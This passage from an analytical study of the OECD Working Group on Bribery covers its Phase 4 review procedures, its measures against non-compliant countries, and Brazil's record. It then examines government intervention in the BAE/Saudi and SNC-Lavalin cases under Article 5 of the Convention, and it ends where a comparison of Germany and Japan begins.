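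In Phase 1, reviewers worked from documents and a questionnaire, and they began visiting countries in Phase 2. In December 2009 the Working Group made the reviews a permanent cycle, with shorter and more focused visits.

Phase 4 began in March 2016. The group planned to finish it in five to seven years, but its calendar runs to 2026. Reviewers now tailor each report to the country and mostly leave out matters that caused no trouble before. This saves effort, but they may miss a country going backwards on one of those matters. The gaps between reviews are also long; Brazil, for example, had four presidents between its Phase 3 and Phase 4 reports.

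### A Phase 4 review from start to finish

Under the OECD's *Phase 4 Monitoring Guide* (2023), two countries act as lead examiners. Where possible, one has a legal system similar to that of the country under review, and one took part in that country's Phase 3 review. Each normally sends two experts and should try to include a law enforcement official who has worked on corruption. For Brazil's review, Colombia sent an official from its companies regulator, and the United Kingdom sent one from the National Crime Agency and one from the Home Office.

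Every party serves as an examiner twice in a cycle and is also examined, so an official who is hard on a colleague knows that their own country could be treated the same way. This could make examiners lenient. The secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, is a partial safeguard, because it writes the first draft of the report and is responsible for applying the same standards to every country.

The country first answers a standard questionnaire and supplementary questions written for it. Reviewers want to know who allegedly paid whom, what investigators did about it and how the case ended. Without those details they cannot judge whether the authorities investigated seriously or whether a suspect's identity affected how they handled the case. But the country need not disclose anything its own laws protect, and it may offer to describe a sensitive case only in conversation. The secretariat also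 does its own research and asks the other parties in writing about their experience working with the country's authorities. The OECD invites written submissions from the public too, but it needs the country's agreement to publish them.

The visit usually lasts two to four days. In Brazil the team spent 15 to 19 May 2023 in Brasilia and São Paulo, and met government agencies, police, prosecutors and judges as well as companies, lawyers, academics and journalists. A main purpose of the visit is to compare their answers, since one agency may describe close co-operation that another has not noticed. The government must make available every official the team asks to meet, but it need only do its best to bring in people from outside government. Its representatives may sit in on the non-government panels if they don't intervene. A lawyer or campaigner who needs official goodwill may well be less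 candid with an official in the room, even though reports such as Brazil's give participants' views without naming them.

The secretariat then drafts a report that includes the lead examiners' views, and the country sends corrections. If the examiners disagree with each other or with the secretariat, the draft must record the disagreement for the whole group to settle.

The draft goes through three readings at the plenary, the group's full meeting in Paris. Delegates debate the substance in the first reading. In the second, they go over the recommendations, summary and press release, and decide whether to impose additional measures. They adopt the text in the third. Between readings, the examiners and the country's delegates meet separately to revise the draft. For Brazil, the whole process took place during a four-day meeting, and the group adopted the report on the third day, 12 October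 2023.

The country under review can argue at every stage and insist that the report include its opinions in full, but it cannot block the report. This rule, called consensus minus one, applies to every aspect of the evaluation. It removes only the reviewed country's veto, so any other party could in principle hold out for softer wording on that country's behalf. Because the discussions are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

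The OECD publishes the report and the press release as soon as it can. The country must translate the main parts into a national language and put them on a government website, so that local journalists and members of parliament can read them. Two years later the country reports in writing on each recommendation, and the group marks each one as implemented, partially implemented or not implemented. A government that thinks a mark is out of date can ask for a new assessment, but normally only once every two years.

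| Timing | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 8 weeks before the supplementary questions go out | Secretariat asks the examining countries to choose experts |
| At least 4 weeks before they go out | Examining countries appoint the experts |
| At least 3 weeks before the plenary | Secretariat sends the draft report to all parties |
| Within 2 months after the plenary | Country publishes translations of the main parts |
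| Within 12 months of adoption | Secretariat reminds the country of its recommendations |
| Within 24 months of adoption | Country submits its written follow-up report |
| At least 6 weeks before the follow-up plenary | Deadline for the secretariat to receive that report |
| At least 2 weeks before the follow-up plenary | All parties receive the examiners' draft conclusions |

### When a government does not act

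If a country ignores recommendations that are central to the Convention, the Working Group can require additional reports and then consider a repeat evaluation. This evaluation, called Phase 4bis in the current round, focuses on the worst deficiencies. The OECD's guide lists eleven further measures for countries that still fail to comply.

Three of the eleven measures increase supervision. The group can require more frequent reports, require the country to write an action plan, or have a sub-group of parties monitor its progress. Four measures involve other people. The chair can write to ministers, and the group can ask the country's ambassador to attend a plenary, send a technical mission, or send a high-level mission. The remaining four are public. The group can issue a formal statement, put a neglected recommendation on an online list of high priorities, suspend the country's progress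 to the next phase, or warn that companies from the country may deserve extra scrutiny.

The group can take these steps in any order, combine them or invent new ones. Suspension is a slightly odd penalty, because the country avoids the next phase but stays under monitoring in the old one. The warning about companies may be the most powerful measure. Banks and business partners might ask more questions of every exporter from that country, which would give honest exporters a reason to complain to their government. In the model of the two exporting states, this would raise the cost of exposure, *c*, without any court or fine. The group must first give the country a confidential warning.

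The OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025) of the plenary of 11–14 March 2025 gives examples of how the group uses these powers. Denmark had been late with its one-year and two-year follow-up reports. Its delegates apologised, but the group still agreed to invite the Danish ambassador to the June meeting. The group considered Poland's action plan insufficient and gave it until June to write another with specific actions and dates. Hungary's revised plan pleased the sub-group monitoring it, but the full group decided to have the chair send a letter anyway and to discuss Hungary again in June.

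The group had already sent a technical and a high-level mission to Slovenia in February, partly online. It welcomed the government's commitment to new laws and asked for a written report a year later. Its January mission to Peru had dealt with prosecutors' independence and changes to the law, and the group wanted an update by June. It also agreed to write to the justice ministers of Norway and Spain. At the same meeting, the United States explained its president's order pausing FCPA enforcement.

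Denmark and Norway have a reputation for clean government, so the group evidently does not reserve these measures for weak or unpopular countries. But the consequences were mild. The group asked most of the governments that had done too little for another report or plan, and the record contains no warning about companies and no suspension.

### Brazil, from the 2019 mission to the 2026 follow-up

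Brazil, for example, had a mixed record. Its Phase 3 review in 2014 left it with 39 recommendations to carry out. By October 2016 it had fully implemented 18 and partially implemented 13, and had not implemented 8. Meanwhile, its police and prosecutors were pursuing Lava Jato ("Car Wash"), an investigation into bribery around the state oil company Petrobras and construction companies such as Odebrecht. Most of the bribes went to Brazilians, but some of the companies had also bribed officials abroad.

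The Working Group's main worry was a plan to widen the offence of "abuse of authority" by judges and prosecutors, which it had been warning Brazil about since 2016. The Senate passed a bill containing the plan on 26 June 2019. In July the group argued in a public statement, the OECD's *Abuse of authority provisions adopted by the Senate raise concerns* (2019), that corrupt people could use such a vague offence to attack the officials investigating them. In October it decided to send a high-level mission as soon as possible, giving Article 5 as its reason in the OECD's *Law enforcement capacity in Brazil to investigate and prosecute foreign bribery* (2019). By then it also objected to Supreme Court injunctions that limited investigators' use of financial intelligence and tax data.

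The mission, with representatives of Italy, Norway, the United States and the secretariat, spent 12 and 13 November in Brasilia. It met the justice minister, Sérgio Moro, the president of the Supreme Court and several members of Congress. It did not meet the prosecutor general, Augusto Aras, or the heads of the two congressional committees on the constitution. The Working Group's chair, Drago Kos, publicly complained of "disappointing last minute cancellations". The OECD's press release, *Brazil must immediately end threats to independence and capacity of law enforcement* (2019), was blunt by diplomatic standards. But the mission came too late to affect the new law, which was due to take effect in January 2020.

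Brazil reported to the group periodically for a year. In March 2021 the group set up a sub-group of the countries that had joined the mission to monitor twelve issues. The Rio Times' *OECD takes unprecedented action against Brazil* noted that Brazil wanted to join the OECD, which gave its government more reason than most to care about the group's opinion. Although the article described the sub-group as permanent, the group ended the arrangement in December 2022, after three years of extra attention to Brazil, and postponed its assessment of ten of the twelve issues to Phase 4.

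The OECD's *Phase 4 evaluation of Brazil* (2023) credited the country with punishing three companies for foreign bribery through settlements known as leniency agreements, and with helping other countries in some of the world's largest corruption cases. But Brazilian authorities had investigated only 28 of the 60 known allegations of foreign bribery, and no individual had a final conviction. The country's first criminal trial for the offence was still going on after almost a decade, and eight of the nine defendants had been acquitted because the limitation period had expired. The OECD's press release, *Brazil must make urgent key reforms to build on its recent progress*, also reported the group's concern that perceived threats to prosecutors' independence were having a chilling effect. This had been the subject of the 2019 mission.

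Brazil's follow-up report was due in October 2025. The group decided to combine it with Brazil's separate reports on challenges to the leniency agreements, and considered them in March 2026. It also took account of a civil society submission and Brazil's reply. Of the 35 Phase 4 recommendations, Brazil had fully implemented 4, partially implemented 15 and not implemented 16.

That is 11 per cent fully implemented, against 46 per cent at the same stage of Phase 3. The comparison is a little unfair, because Phase 4 concentrates on the problems a country failed to fix earlier, which are likely to be the hard ones. Still, the group had said in 2023 that it expected Brazil to solve the problem of time limits by the follow-up, and Brazil had not. Brazil also had not adopted stronger protections against undue influence in foreign bribery cases, which the group had made a priority.

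The group marked Brazil fairly strictly. Under a Brazilian decree, the maximum fine for a company is generally the lower of 20 per cent of its revenue and three times the advantage it sought or gained. A company with revenue of 1 billion reais that gained 20 million from a bribe would pay at most 60 million, although 20 per cent of its revenue is 200 million. The group wanted the higher limit to apply. Brazil replied that it should first study how the rule worked, and that the lower limit had determined the fine in only 11 of 158 cases. The group pointed out that none of those cases involved foreign bribery and that it had asked for a new limit, not a study. It marked the recommendation as not implemented. It also gave no credit for a proposed law on money laundering by companies, because it counts only enacted laws.

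Reviewers could also be generous. Brazil sent some information about whistleblower protection too late for anyone to verify. The Working Group accepted it, marked the recommendation as partially implemented and left the checking to Phase 5.

Brazil had also made progress. Police had opened four new foreign bribery inquiries, and courts had convicted several defendants in two new trials, though these convictions were under appeal. The tax authority had uncovered one of the two schemes and customs the other, the kind of detection by ordinary agencies that the 2021 recommendation calls for. It is unclear whether the reviews contributed to this. They do not seem to have had much influence on Congress or the Supreme Court, which would have to act on most of the group's unmet demands. Officials who answer the OECD's questionnaires can set up a web page or a training course, as several Brazilian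 agencies did, but they can't pass a law. Brazil now has to write an action plan and report again in March 2027 on six recommendations and three court-related issues.

### Two other anti-corruption reviews

Many of the same governments are also reviewed under the United Nations Convention against Corruption, a much broader treaty. The UNCAC Coalition, a network of campaign groups, compared several review systems in *Strengthening the UNCAC Implementation Review Mechanism* (2022). Under the UN review, only an executive summary has to be published. In the first cycle 97 states chose to publish the full report, but in the second only 27 had done so by October 2022. Reviewers don't have to meet civil society groups, and there was no formal procedure for checking whether a state had followed the recommendations it received. The coalition repeated this last criticism in *Enhancing anti-corruption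 efforts globally* (2025).

The UN system may improve. On 6 November 2026, Huter (2026) reported in *Coalition Welcomes The Adoption Of Of The Documents For The Next Phase* that the parties had adopted the documents for its next phase that day and that the coalition hoped for more openness and better results.

The Working Group's reviews more closely resemble those of the Council of Europe's Group of States against Corruption (GRECO). GRECO also visits countries, consults outsiders and grades how fully each recommendation has been implemented, but it asks for a progress report after 18 months rather than 24. Publication requires the country's consent, which nearly all give. The grades are easy to turn into headlines, as in *GRECO finds progress on anti-corruption reforms, with two recommendations still outstanding* (Brodie, 2026), which reports that Monaco has fully implemented 10 of 24 recommendations.

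The OECD's system is thus stricter than the UN's on publication and follow-up, and stricter than GRECO's because a country has no say over publication. But the most important difference may be the subject of the reviews. GRECO's recent rounds have dealt with matters such as officials' conflicts of interest, where a country that fails mostly harms itself. The Working Group's reviewers are also competitors of the country under review, so they have a commercial reason to read the report carefully, which UN reviewers generally lack. They may also have reasons to keep quiet if their own exporters pay bribes.

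### Designing Phase 5

The Working Group began to design the next round of reviews in 2026, as Phase 4 neared its end. Its public survey, open from 30 April to 25 May, drew responses from 99 stakeholders, 48 of whom attended a meeting on 24 June in Paris or online (OECD, 2026). *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (Bonucci and Daniel, 2026), written by two participants, gives the fullest account. Nicola Bonucci is a former legal director of the OECD and co-author of the commentary on the Convention's history, so he writes as a supporter of the system.

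Their most serious criticism is that the group relies heavily on enforcement figures that governments supply themselves, which are least reliable when a government is under-enforcing or reporting selectively. The figures omit cases that nobody opened and are slow to show a decline in enforcement. In the earlier model, *p*, the chance of exposure, is therefore probably lowest for the states that most need exposing. Bonucci and Daniel suggest that business groups, bar associations, academics and campaigners each name a contact who would send the secretariat evidence in a common format before each plenary. This would also give some protection to people who fear retaliation for reporting that their government has stopped enforcing the law, a danger that participants raised at the meeting.

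They also argue against lighter reviews for countries with a good record, though Phase 4 already adjusts each review to the country and many people want to take this further. A country that used to enforce the law vigorously can stop quite suddenly, and a lighter review would then come at the wrong time. They want reviewers to spend less effort on statutes, which are now mostly adequate, and more on how long investigations take and what they achieve.

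Anything more ambitious is difficult in practice because several governments complain of fatigue from overlapping reviews by different international bodies, and the Working Group has little money. At the March 2025 plenary, Canada and the United Kingdom asked how to pay for the chair's travel. The group held four plenaries a year from 2020 to 2024, then three in 2025, and scheduled three for 2026, though the OECD gives no reason for the change. The proposal for named contacts is partly a response to these constraints, since it requires no new institution.

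Country rankings caused more disagreement. Some participants wanted short comparisons of countries, to reach people who will never read a hundred-page report. Parties resist them because readers would treat them as league tables. Bonucci and Daniel prefer comparisons by theme, which they think would bring most of the benefit with less diplomatic trouble. That may give up too much, because a ranking would embarrass ministers more than a thematic chapter would, and embarrassment is the group's main means of pressure. But a ranking would first need better data and a sound measure. If the OECD ranked countries by the number of cases, a government could rise by opening many small ones, and a country with honest exporters would look negligent.

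The OECD had not announced a decision on the design of Phase 5 by late November 2026. The Working Group's next plenary is on 8–11 December.

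## Government intervention in the BAE and SNC-Lavalin cases

Article 5 leaves foreign bribery cases to each party's own rules, but bars the parties from letting national economic interest, foreign relations or the identity of those involved influence these cases. Most governments have never had to explain publicly how they interpret this article. The British government had to after prosecutors dropped an inquiry into the arms company BAE Systems in December 2006 because of a Saudi threat, and the Canadian government did in 2019, when newspapers reported that ministers had tried to spare SNC-Lavalin a conviction.

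### The Saudi threat

Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) opened an inquiry in July 2004 into payments connected with Al-Yamamah, the contracts under which BAE supplied military aircraft to Saudi Arabia. In October 2005 the SFO ordered BAE to disclose its payments to agents and consultants. BAE responded with a confidential memorandum asking the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, to stop the investigation. It argued that the inquiry would damage relations with Saudi Arabia and that Britain would probably lose its largest export contract in a decade. Article 5 of the Convention rules out both reasons, and the SFO official in charge of the case sent BAE's solicitors the text. This chronology comes from the High Court's 2008 judgment in *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade*, a later challenge by two campaign groups.

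Goldsmith asked ministers for their views on the public interest. In its letter, his office pointed them to Article 5 and reminded them that he had promised the Working Group in 2004 to disregard the factors the article prohibits. The cabinet secretary discussed those factors anyway in his reply, including the hoped-for sale of Typhoon fighters, reasoning that Article 5 might not apply to an "early view" of whether an investigation was viable. He also stressed Saudi help against terrorism. In January 2006 Goldsmith and the SFO's director, Robert Wardle, decided to continue the investigation.

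By July the SFO was about to get access to Swiss bank accounts. According to a newspaper report, Prince Bandar bin Sultan then went to Downing Street and told Tony Blair's chief of staff to get the inquiry stopped, or Saudi Arabia would cancel the Typhoon purchase and end its intelligence and diplomatic co-operation. The government did not dispute this account in court, so the judges relied on it, but pointed out that the prince had had no opportunity to give his own.

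The prosecutors resisted at first. Goldsmith's office wrote in October that if the case was sound, it would be wrong to drop it because of the threat. The SFO's assistant director, Helen Garlick, said that ministers had made the same predictions a year earlier and that nothing had happened. Wardle changed his mind after three meetings with the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia, who told him that "British lives on British streets" were at risk. On 8 December Blair urged Goldsmith to reconsider on grounds of national security, though he also mentioned concern about the Typhoon negotiations. Wardle closed the investigation on 14 December.

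The SFO announced that it had given no weight to commercial interests or the national economic interest, and Goldsmith assured Parliament that relations with another state had carried no weight either. Six months later Blair told reporters that continuing the investigation would have wrecked a vital strategic relationship and led to the loss of thousands of British jobs. His remark shows how hard it is to verify a rule about motives when the permitted and forbidden reasons favour the same decision. It doesn't prove that Wardle acted to protect jobs, because Blair did not make the decision.

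Wardle could more easily have justified dropping the case by calling the evidence weak. Under the bribery law of the time, a payment might be lawful if the recipient's employer had approved it, and BAE maintained that the Saudi state had. Goldsmith thought this made the case weak, but the SFO disagreed. The legal blog Head of Legal quotes Baroness Hale, one of the judges in the final appeal, who said that a lesser person might have agreed with Goldsmith about the evidence. If Wardle had done so, outsiders would have had very little to review, since prosecutors routinely drop weak cases. A government that interferes more discreetly may therefore never be questioned under Article 5.

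### National security and the courts

On 10 April 2008 the High Court ruled that Wardle had acted unlawfully. It relied mainly on the principle in English law that a prosecutor may submit to a threat only if there is no alternative. Apparently nobody had told the Saudis that threats could not legally stop the inquiry.

The judges rejected the campaigners' argument that Article 5 barred prosecutors from considering national security, since the Convention doesn't mention it. The article's first sentence preserves national rules, and the codes for prosecutors in Britain and Canada let them consider harm to security or international relations. The Working Group had examined both codes without objecting. It had also accepted a German rule letting prosecutors drop cases that risked severe disadvantage to the country.

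But the judges recognized that this could weaken the ban on considering foreign relations. A state that wants to protect its officials will make the most damaging threat it can, and a powerful ally is likely to threaten to withhold intelligence. If the threatened government may treat this as a security problem rather than a problem in relations with another state, the ban prohibits very little. States that define security broadly will also take business from competitors that define it narrowly.

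The judges could see only one workable solution, the doctrine of necessity in customary international law. It excuses a state for breaching an obligation if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously harm the essential interests of the states to which it owes the obligation. The state cannot be the sole judge of whether these conditions hold. The court declined to apply the doctrine, however, because the parties had entrusted the uniform interpretation of the Convention to the Working Group.

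The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the ruling on 30 July. According to the New Law Journal's *Law Reports* (2008), the Lords found that Wardle had acted within his discretion in putting the protection of British lives before an important investigation. They also held that Article 5 did not govern his decision, since Parliament had never made it part of domestic law. One reason they gave was Wardle's evidence that he would have closed the case even if he had thought that this breached the Convention.

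The British government had meanwhile told the Working Group that the High Court would probably decide whether the closure was compatible with Article 5. The High Court left that question to the Working Group, whose examiners then wrote that a country report was not the place to interpret the article. No one with the authority to decide the question has ever done so.

Davis thinks there is little doubt that Britain broke Article 5 if the article's words have their ordinary meaning, because the Saudi threat concerned precisely the effect on relations with another state. The best defence came from Goldsmith, who told the House of Lords that neither Britain nor any other country would have signed a treaty that stopped it from considering national security. He was probably right, and the High Court accepted much of his argument. But the argument supports an exception only for real emergencies,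 and whether this was one depends on how hard the government looked for another solution.

### The repeat evaluation of 2008

The Working Group expressed serious concerns in January 2007, and in March it ordered a repeat evaluation, Phase 2bis, to cover the BAE decision and Britain's failure to modernise its bribery laws. The examiners came from Canada and France. France had a commercial interest because, shortly before the inquiry ended, Prince Bandar had spent a week in Paris discussing the purchase of other fighter aircraft with President Jacques Chirac. There is no sign that this interest affected the review.

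The British government co-operated only partly with the OECD Working Group on Bribery. It responded to a 125-item questionnaire with a memorandum that did not indicate which question it was answering, and it left many questions out, including some on Al-Yamamah. In March 2007 it told the group that what ministers might have said about the case was no concern of the OECD. The ministers' letters became public only in February 2008, through a lawsuit by two campaign groups. The High Court also noted that British officials had not mentioned the explicit Saudi threat in their account to the Working Group in early 2007. The reviewers therefore owed much of their best evidence to the campaign groups and an English court, and many parties to the Convention could not be relied on to have similar groups or courts.

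In the OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), the examiners assumed for the sake of argument that national security could be a legitimate reason for dropping a case. They proposed that when prosecutors hear permitted and forbidden reasons together, they must subject the permitted ones to "strict scrutiny", and that this scrutiny should increase with the strength of the forbidden reasons.

The examiners were not convinced that British prosecutors had examined the danger closely enough. The SFO heard about it directly only from the ambassador, who had apparently also been involved in negotiating the Typhoon sale, and never consulted the intelligence services. Goldsmith did speak to them, but by his own account their head said only that the Saudis "might" withdraw co-operation. The examiners also found very little evidence that the government had considered other responses, such as consulting allies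 or raising the threat at the UN Security Council, which requires states to co-operate against terrorism.

Four of the five judges in the House of Lords had doubted that Wardle could responsibly have decided otherwise, and pointed out that a prosecutor has no diplomatic access to the Saudi government. The examiners replied that the government did have diplomats and should have used them. This is a good answer, and reviewers can apply the examiners' test without second-guessing secret intelligence. But a government could drop the next case and still pass the test by consulting more people and keeping better minutes.

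The examiners recommended that Britain consider reopening the investigation if circumstances changed. It did not, and according to Davis, the examiners recorded their disappointment in the next full review, in 2012.

American prosecutors did more. In December 2006 Garlick had warned that they might take up the case, and by the following summer they were investigating BAE. In February 2010 the company agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to make false statements to the American government, including about its safeguards against bribery, and to pay $400 million. The court papers described benefits BAE had provided to a Saudi official. On the same day BAE agreed with the SFO to pay £30 million and admit keeping inadequate accounting records about a radar sale to Tanzania. A court fined it £500,000 that December, and the rest of the £30 million was to go to the people of Tanzania.

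BAE was never convicted of bribery in Britain or the United States, and its British plea had nothing to do with Saudi Arabia. In the earlier model, *pc*, the expected cost of exposure, was too low to change the government's decision in the Saudi case, even though exposure was almost total. The company was punished mainly through *qF*, the risk of prosecution abroad.

### Where the Bribery Act came from

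The Working Group also warned in October 2008 that uncertainty about British law might lead business partners and development banks to make extra checks on British companies. The OECD (2008) said that Britain had not successfully prosecuted any company for bribery in the ten years since it ratified the Convention. Parliament passed the Bribery Act 2010 eighteen months later, though the longer history makes it less certain that the warning was the cause.

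| Date | Working Group | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | | The Law Commission, the official law reform body, calls bribery law uncertain and inconsistent and drafts a bill |
| December 1999 | Urges a law specifically against foreign bribery | The government insists that existing law covers it |
| 2001 | | Parliament extends the old offences to foreign officials |
| October 2002 | Asks for a comprehensive statute | |
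| 2003 | | The government publishes a draft bill, a parliamentary committee attacks it, and ministers promise another |
| March 2005 | Repeats its request and asks for changes on corporate liability | |
| December 2005 | | The government abandons the bill and starts a new consultation |
| March 2007 | Orders the repeat evaluation | The government sends the subject back to the Law Commission |
| October 2008 | Issues the warning and demands quarterly reports | |
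| November 2008 | | The Law Commission publishes its final proposals |
| April 2010 | | Parliament passes the Bribery Act |

The contents of the Act are the best evidence for the Working Group's influence. As late as March 2007 the government opposed a separate offence of bribing foreign officials, but the Act contains one. It also removed the requirement for the attorney general to consent to bribery prosecutions, another of the group's demands.

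The Act's most important change was to make it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery on its behalf, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent it. Under the old law, prosecutors generally had to prove the guilt of someone senior enough to represent the company's "directing mind", which is very difficult in a large business. The Working Group had asked for changes to corporate liability since 2005. The Law Commission decided in its first consultation not to develop proposals on the subject, and in its October 2008 report the group still hoped the Commission would reconsider. A month later the Commission recommended a corporate offence in its final report, and Parliament made the offence stricter by removing the need to prove negligence.

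The October warning could not have caused this only a month later, because the Commission must have started writing its proposals long before. It could have been responding to the group's earlier criticism, but it had wanted to replace the old bribery laws even before the Convention came into force. Acorn (2018), in *Twenty Years of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, traces much of Britain's experimentation, including the new corporate offence, to the country's high standard for convicting companies of crimes. British lawyers already knew about this problem, but their own complaints had not been enough to get a bill through Parliament.

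The group had also asked for a new law in 1999, 2002 and 2005 and had obtained only the amendments of 2001. The scandal was the new factor after 2006. Journalists and campaigners kept the BAE decision in the news, and the lawsuit produced embarrassing documents. Transparency International's *OECD report deplores UK anti bribery record* (2008) criticised ministers for still promising a bill "next year", eight years after their first promise, and reported that other states were especially angry about BAE. The effects of the scandal and the review are hard to separate, because the scandal helped to bring about the repeat evaluation, which critics at home then cited against the government. For example, UNICORN, a trade union organisation, quoted the group's decision to a parliamentary committee in its *Select Committee on International Development Written Evidence*.

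The American prosecution probably affected BAE more than it affected the Bribery Act. The bill was already before Parliament when BAE settled, and American prosecutors did not need a new British law to charge the company. Their investigation may still have made ministers uncomfortable about leaving such cases to another country.

Jongen (2021), in *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*, warns against inferring too much when a reform follows a recommendation. The government may have planned the reform anyway, and several international bodies usually review its anti-corruption laws at the same time. The claim that the Working Group's warning produced the Bribery Act is therefore too strong. The Law Commission wrote most of the Act, and the BAE affair made further delay embarrassing. The group's clearest contributions were to keep corporate liability on the agenda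 and to set dates by which ministers needed something to report. The government sent the subject back to the Law Commission in March 2007, shortly before it had to submit a written report to the group, and the timing strongly suggests that it wanted to have progress to show.

Enforcement was also changing before the Act. By August 2008 Britain had 24 open foreign bribery investigations and had obtained its first conviction, of a security company's managing director who had paid £83,000 to two Ugandan officials. He received a five-month suspended sentence. But the OECD reported that the SFO had failed to get protected funding for its overseas corruption unit and that the SFO's new director was considering disbanding the unit. The director also planned to put more emphasis on consumer fraud.

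### SNC-Lavalin and the 9,000 jobs

In February 2015 Canadian police charged SNC-Lavalin, a Montreal engineering company, and two related companies with fraud and with bribing Libyan officials between 2001 and 2011. A bribery conviction would have barred them from federal contracts for ten years. The company lobbied for a law that would let it settle without a conviction, as companies could in the United States and Britain, and in 2018 the government included one in a long budget bill. Davis describes what followed in detail.

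The new settlements, called remediation agreements, were meant partly to protect employees, pensioners and customers who had done nothing wrong. But in foreign bribery cases the prosecutor had to disregard the factors that Article 5 prohibits, including "the national economic interest". The law contained no guidance on how a prosecutor could protect a company's workers without considering the economic interest in their jobs.

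In September 2018 the director of public prosecutions declined to negotiate an agreement with SNC-Lavalin, and the attorney general, Jody Wilson-Raybould, refused to overrule the decision. The company led Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to believe that a conviction would eliminate about 9,000 Canadian jobs. Many of them were in Quebec, which was about to hold an election and where Trudeau had his parliamentary seat. For several months Trudeau, other ministers and their staff pressed Wilson-Raybould to reconsider. Trudeau moved her to another ministry in January 2019. She later resigned from the cabinet, and the Liberal Party expelled her from its parliamentary group.

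The *Globe and Mail* revealed the pressure on 7 February. Canada's ethics commissioner opened an investigation the next day, and a parliamentary committee began hearings. The Working Group said on 11 March that it was concerned and would follow these proceedings. In August the commissioner found that Trudeau had broken conflict-of-interest law. Trudeau said he would not apologise for standing up for Canadian jobs. His party lost its majority in October but stayed in power.

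That December a subsidiary of SNC-Lavalin pleaded guilty to one count of fraud. It received a C$280 million fine, a Canadian record for fraud or foreign bribery, and three years' probation. A jury had just convicted a former senior executive, who was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison. But the company itself avoided a bribery conviction and said it expected to remain free to bid for contracts, so an ordinary plea bargain had given it most of what it had wanted from a remediation agreement.

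### Whether jobs can be a lawful reason

Trudeau's lawyers argued that saving jobs was not a matter of "national economic interest". Donald Johnston, a Canadian who had headed the OECD when governments negotiated the Convention, took a similar view in a newspaper article. Davis rejects this argument because voters' jobs are just the kind of interest that tempts a government to protect a local company. But he thinks a prosecutor may sometimes take jobs into account, a view he bases on his general theory of why states make promises about law enforcement.

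The theory holds that states worry that other states might enforce the law too little, enforce it more harshly against foreigners, or conceal either practice. Treaties therefore require states to enforce the law effectively, without discrimination and transparently. The wording is usually vague for practical reasons. A treaty could require a result, such as less bribery, but nobody can measure bribery well enough to check compliance. It could instead prescribe what officials must do, but the list would be endless, and criminals would soon find the gaps.

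One solution is to ban certain reasons for a decision, as Article 5 does. The list of banned reasons is short, and evidence that an official acted for one of them can substitute for harder-to-get evidence of weak or biased enforcement. Where the wording is ambiguous, Davis would choose the meaning that best addresses the concerns that led states to agree to the provision.

The phrase "national economic interest" has at least three possible meanings. Prosecutors might be allowed to consider foreign economic interests but not their own country's. A Canadian prosecutor could then spare a company to save jobs in Brazil but not in Quebec, which would be an odd result. Or prosecutors might have to ignore all economic interests, though this makes the word "national" redundant. Davis prefers a third meaning, in which prosecutors may consider economic harm if they give equal weight to harm at home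 and abroad.

Suppose convicting a company would destroy 9,000 Canadian jobs, but a rival in Norway would take over its contracts and hire 6,000 people. Under Davis's reading, the prosecutor could consider the net loss of 3,000 jobs, but could not ignore the Norwegian jobs or treat a foreign company in the same position more harshly. Davis adds that, under their guidelines, American prosecutors are supposed to consider the harm a conviction would do to innocent people. A total ban on economic considerations would therefore call into question the practice of the United States, which enforces the law most.

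This reading is fair in principle but hard to police. Davis admits that nobody can be sure whether Canada discriminated without seeing how it would have treated an identical foreign company, and such a company rarely exists. The lobbying is also one-sided, because SNC-Lavalin could tell ministers about workers in Montreal while no one in Ottawa spoke for its competitors' future employees. A total ban is cruder, but a reviewer can check compliance by reading the prosecutor's file, which is a considerable advantage in a treaty among competitors who distrust each other.

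Even on Davis's more lenient reading, the Trudeau government may have broken other parts of Article 5. If the article's first sentence obliges states to follow their own legal principles, then pressuring an attorney general who was supposed to decide independently violated it. Helping SNC-Lavalin because of which company it was would also have breached the rule against considering the identity of the accused.

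### Changing a case and changing the law

The Working Group did not get the BAE inquiry reopened, and its statement on SNC-Lavalin came after the newspapers, Parliament and the ethics commissioner had taken up the case. The key Canadian officials had made their decision six months before the statement. A committee that meets in Paris a few times a year has little chance to influence a decision that ministers and prosecutors reach in private within a few weeks.

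Peer review had more success with the rules that govern officials who decide on prosecutions. In 2008 the Lords could treat Article 5 as irrelevant to Wardle's decision because it was not in British law. By contrast, Canadian prosecutors in 2018 had a statute that repeated Article 5's prohibitions almost word for word. This may be why Wilson-Raybould's position held and Wardle's did not. The two cases are hard to compare, though, because he faced a threat to lives and she faced a threat to jobs.

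The two cases may also be connected. The Working Group had asked Britain since 2005 to write Article 5 into its guidance for prosecutors. Britain added a reference to the article in one manual in January 2008 and included similar language in its 2014 code for settlements with companies. According to Davis, the Canadian law followed both Article 5 and this British code. If so, the BAE review may have helped prevent a settlement with SNC-Lavalin ten years later, although it failed to save the BAE investigation. There is no direct evidence that the Canadian drafters had the review in mind, but Canada had supplied three of the review's examiners.

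The Canadian restriction applies only to foreign bribery. It therefore did not bind prosecutors in 2022, when SNC-Lavalin obtained a remediation agreement after all, over bribes connected with the repair of a bridge in Montreal.

Better laws did not quickly produce many cases in Britain or Canada. Acorn found in 2018 that each had completed only a handful of foreign bribery enforcement actions, while the United States and Germany had completed hundreds. In its 2023 Phase 4 report on Canada, the Working Group still found too little enforcement. At its plenary of 17–20 March 2026, the group adopted a follow-up report on how far Canada has carried out the 2023 recommendations (OECD, 2026).

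## Germany and Japan: enforcement with and without a major scandal

Britain passed the Bribery Act after both years of critical reviews and a famous scandal, so its history can't show which of the two is needed for reform. Germany and Japan are a better comparison. They are the second and third largest exporters among the Convention's parties, and the same committee has reviewed both since their foreign bribery laws took effect on the same day in February 1999. But Germany had the Siemens case, in which prosecutors caught one of its biggest companies paying bribes around the world, while Japan had no foreign bribery scandal of that size.

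Plausibly, reviews give governments a ready list of reforms, and a scandal gives them the political will to act on it. This theory would be weakened if a government adopted the Working Group's reforms in a quiet period, if prosecutions rose without a scandal, or if a reform on the list failed even after a major scandal. Japan has since reformed its law without a scandal, and Germany has not adopted the reform that the Working Group most wanted, despite having had a major scandal.

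### Why Germany changed its law on time

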